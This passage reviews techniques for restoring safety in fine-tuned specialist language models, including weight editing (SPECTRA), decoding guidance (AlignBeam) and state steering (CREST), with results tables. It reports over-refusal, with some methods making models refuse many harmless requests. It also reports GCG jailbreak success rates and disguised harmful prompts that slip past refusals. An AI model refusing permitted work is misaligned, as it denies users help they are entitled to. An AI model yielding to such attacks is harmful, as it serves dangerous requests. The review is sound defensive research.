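Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, edit the weights to strengthen refusal directly. Their method, SPECTRA, starts with the aligned model that the specialist was fine-tuned from. Like Aziz and colleagues, they look for a direction in its internal states that separates harmful from harmless prompts. They search many layers and token positions, then choose the direction r that best controls refusal. Removing r should make the model answer harmful prompts, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

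Next, they run harmful prompts through the specialist and find the directions that account for most of a weight matrix's output. If Π is the operation that keeps only those directions, the new matrix is

W_new = W + α · r rᵀ Π W.

A layer output h becomes h + α · ( r · Πh ) · r, where r is the refusal direction and Π removes the parts of h that don't resemble the outputs for harmful prompts. The push toward refusal depends on how much of what remains lies along r.

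For example, suppose each output is two numbers, harmful prompts mostly produce outputs along (0.8, 0.6), r is (1, 0) and α is 0.5. If a harmful prompt's output is (4, 3), it lies exactly along that direction, and the method changes it to (6, 3). If a harmless prompt's output is (−3, 4), it is at right angles to that direction and stays the same. Real harmful and harmless prompts do not separate this cleanly, so the method has to be tested on harmless ones.

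The refusal direction works better when it comes from the original model than from the specialist. The GCG attack adds optimized text to a harmful request. In a medical Llama 2, a version of the edit without Π lowered the attack's success rate from 31 to 4 percent with the original model's direction and to 25 percent with the specialist's own.

The table shows results for the full method, before and after the edit. The first two columns give the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded. The last column gives accuracy, measured for medicine on questions about research abstracts, for law on recognizing hearsay, and for finance on FinanceBench.

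| Specialist | GCG attacks | Harmful requests in its field | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, medicine | 31 / 6 | 28.8 / 11.6 | 77.5 / 77.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, law | 66 / 43 | 17.0 / 6.5 | 65.2 / 63.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, finance | 62 / 47 | 8.5 / 7.1 | 66.7 / 70.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, medicine | 36 / 0 | 20.0 / 5.4 | 95.5 / 95.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, finance | 66 / 1 | 71.8 / 7.0 | 68.0 / 66.7 |

The gains were much larger for Gemma than for the legal and financial Llama models. The financial Llama model's improvement on finance requests comes from only two of 142 prompts. All three Llama specialists had refused every direct harmful request on a general test before the edit, so SPECTRA mainly made them harder to attack.

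Gemma's financial version gained the most safety but also had the largest losses on other tests. Its average score on five general tests fell by 2.0 points, and its score on one of them, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from 91.0 to 86.0. In long conversations, its score for following earlier instructions fell from 29.4 to 13.0 percent. But other models improved on the conversation test and all the scores were low, so that drop is weak evidence of a lost skill.

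On 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions, SPECTRA changed the over-refusal rate by between −0.8 and +1.3 points, while SafeMERGE, which merges selected layers, raised it by an average of 15.0 points. But few of Alpaca's general instructions resemble harmful requests. A pharmacist's question about a lethal dose would better test whether a medical model now refuses too much. Chhabra and colleagues chose the strength and the number of directions separately for each model, so another team would have to repeat this tuning.

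### AlignBeam: help with the first few tokens

Chawla and colleagues propose AlignBeam, which leaves the specialist's weights unchanged. A small aligned model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, helps choose the first six tokens of each answer, and the specialist writes the rest.

At each of these steps, the software takes the small model's 50 most likely tokens, turns them into text, and looks for the same text in the specialist's vocabulary. For every token with a match, it calculates

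mixed score = α · P(token, small model) + (1 − α) · P(token, specialist),

then rescales the scores so that they sum to 1. Suppose the specialist gives "Sure" a 70 percent probability and "I", as in "I can't help with that," 10 percent. The small model gives them 5 and 90 percent. With α = 0.5, "Sure" scores 37.5 percent and "I" scores 50, so the answer begins like a refusal.

By default, AlignBeam starts three answers with the three highest-scoring first tokens. It extends each one using mixed scores, then the specialist finishes them and a judge model chooses the least harmful. The default setting also ignores text that the specialist would need several tokens to write. AlignBeam excludes any token outside the small model's top 50, so a technical term that the small model would rarely use can't appear in the first six tokens.

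A few tokens make a large difference because refusals usually begin with a stock phrase. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, mixing three tokens raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 17.5 to 92.7 percent. Mixing 20 tokens added only another 4.6 points.

On another general set, AlignBeam raised the medical model's refusal rate from 16.8 to 78.4 percent and the financial model's from 23.4 to 79.6 percent. On 900 harmful medical prompts, many of which used clinical or academic language, it raised the share of the medical model's answers that a safety classifier rated as safe from 77.3 to 96.8 percent.

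It was much less effective when longer prompts disguised the harmful request. The medical model's refusal rate on these prompts rose only from 14.1 to 16.2 percent, and the financial model's fell from 42.7 to 33.2 percent. Chawla and colleagues attribute the fall to their method, which counts refusals by looking for set phrases. They write that a judge model found the answers safer, but their table shows that the judge's safety score also fell, from 43.2 to 41.4 percent.

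Applying AlignBeam to a model that is already well aligned can make it less safe. Chawla and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on wealth management data. The fine-tuned model handled 81.4 percent of disguised requests properly by itself, but only 62.9 percent with AlignBeam. The small model that AlignBeam uses to correct the specialist may have been easier to mislead than the specialist itself.

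Some specialist models write a refusal and then answer anyway. A math model did this often enough that Chawla and colleagues extended the mixing to 20 tokens, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

AlignBeam also increased over-refusal. Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of harmless requests rose from 10 to 26 percent on one test and from 11.0 to 22.3 percent on another. With AlignBeam, the wealth management model appeared to refuse 53 of 100 harmless requests. The phrase list used to detect refusals includes words such as "illegal" and "harmful," which can occur in useful answers, so the true rates may be lower.

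The task scores barely changed, with math falling from 77.0 to 76.6 percent and a medical test from 13.1 to 12.7 percent. However, these tests used a milder setting than the one that produced the safety gains, with one answer instead of three, no judge, and a more permissive prompt for the small model. They do not show how much skill remains in the stricter setting. The medical score also started so low that it had little room to fall.

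### Can a general model guide a specialist?

In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) object to methods that use a general model to influence a specialist model's choice of tokens. They argue that the general model lacks the specialist knowledge to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, so its guidance can spoil good answers as easily as it prevents harmful ones.

BlendIn mixes the token probabilities of a specialist model and a guiding model wherever the specialist is uncertain. Mathstral 7B solved 79.0 percent of a set of grade-school math problems by itself but only 27.7 percent when Qwen3-8B guided it. However, 84.8 percent of the answers marked wrong contained the right number. Qwen3's guidance had caused Mathstral to keep writing after it solved the problem, and the scoring program then took a later number as the answer.

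Guidance did great damage here, mostly because of a mismatch in when to stop rather than an inability to recognize correct math. With three other general models as guides, accuracy fell only to between 75.8 and 76.5 percent. Two of them, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, solved 88 and 90 percent of English grade-school problems in the MPO experiments. The prompts may have differed, but those scores make it unlikely that the guides were worse at such math than Mathstral.

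AlignBeam's results also count against the broad form of the argument. A general model with three billion parameters steered a math specialist from another model family with almost no loss in accuracy. Because it influenced only the first tokens, it couldn't stop the specialist from ending its answer. The same small model made the medical specialist much safer on clinical prompts, so a guide model can recognize many harmful requests without being able to check the specialist's medical content.

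The argument is more convincing when the harm is in the answer rather than the request. If a nurse asks for a child's dose and the specialist model gives ten times the right amount, a general model may fail to detect the error because the question is legitimate and the answer sounds professional. Tests that count refusals of harmful requests do not cover this case.

Gan and colleagues propose CREST, which changes the specialist's internal states instead of mixing token probabilities. They first run 100 safe and unsafe prompts through both models and fit a matrix that translates the general model's states into the specialist's. When a user asks something, the specialist generates up to 15 tokens by itself. CREST then compares the specialist's state with those from safe and unsafe answers. If the state seems safe, the specialist continues without intervention. Otherwise, CREST takes a direction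 toward a safer answer from the general model, translates it, and adds it to the specialist's states for 50 tokens. The specialist then finishes the answer alone.

Gan and colleagues overstate when they write that this makes it structurally impossible to suppress the specialist's decision to stop. Changing a model's internal states also changes the probabilities it computes from them, including the probability of stopping, so the 50-token limit is the better safeguard.

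The measured benefits are small. In code, the share of insecure answers fell from 18 to 14 percent, a drop of about 14 answers out of 351 that could be due to chance. The math model's score on safety-related questions rose from 92 to 96 percent, compared with 95 percent for Nudging, an older method that replaces uncertain tokens. The medical model already refused 99 percent of unsafe requests, so it had almost no room to improve. Steering changed the task scores by at most one point, although the coding model solved only about 23 percent of its problems in this setup, far fewer than expected of a coding specialist.

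### Requirements and test coverage

The choice of method depends first on where the specialist came from:

| Method | What it needs besides the specialist | Shared base model | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESTA | The original aligned model and about 100 harmful questions with answers | Yes | Unchanged |
| MergeAlign | The base model and its aligned version | Yes | Unchanged |
| SPECTRA | The original aligned model, with harmful and harmless prompts | Yes | Unchanged |
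| AlignBeam | Any small aligned model | No | About 2 to 6.6 times as long |
| CREST | Any aligned model, with 100 safe and unsafe prompts | No | 1.3 times as long |

Models with the same base usually share a vocabulary, so a team can add their weights directly unless the specialist's developers added tokens, as Breeze's did. Earlier methods for mixing token probabilities also required a shared vocabulary. AlignBeam avoids this requirement by matching tokens through their text, and CREST avoids it by translating internal states.

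If models related to the specialist are available, changing the specialist's weights is usually the better first choice, because the team does the work once and users don't wait longer for responses. Merging Llama 3 8B took three to four minutes on one data-center processor. In its standard setting, AlignBeam increased the medical model's average response time from 2.6 to 13.7 seconds. Its fastest setting only doubles the response time and keeps about 80 percent of the safety gain. This could suit a team that has a specialist of unknown origin and can accept more refusals.

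Nearly all of these results come from models with four to nine billion parameters. The exception is a test of AlignBeam on Llama 3.1 70B, a general base model. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 16.4 to 87.3 percent on one set, but refusals of harmless ones rose from 8.2 to 30.2 percent. Chawla and colleagues did not test a specialist model of that size, so the effect on specialist skill in large models is unknown.

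The RESTA and MergeAlign studies used only general safety prompts, which can be a poor guide to how a specialized model behaves in its own field. Before repair with SPECTRA, the financial version of Gemma complied with 21 percent of direct harmful requests on a general test but 71.8 percent of those about finance. Besides harmful requests from the field, a team also needs harmless questions, such as an auditor asking how embezzlers hide transfers, to find out whether the repaired model still helps its intended users.
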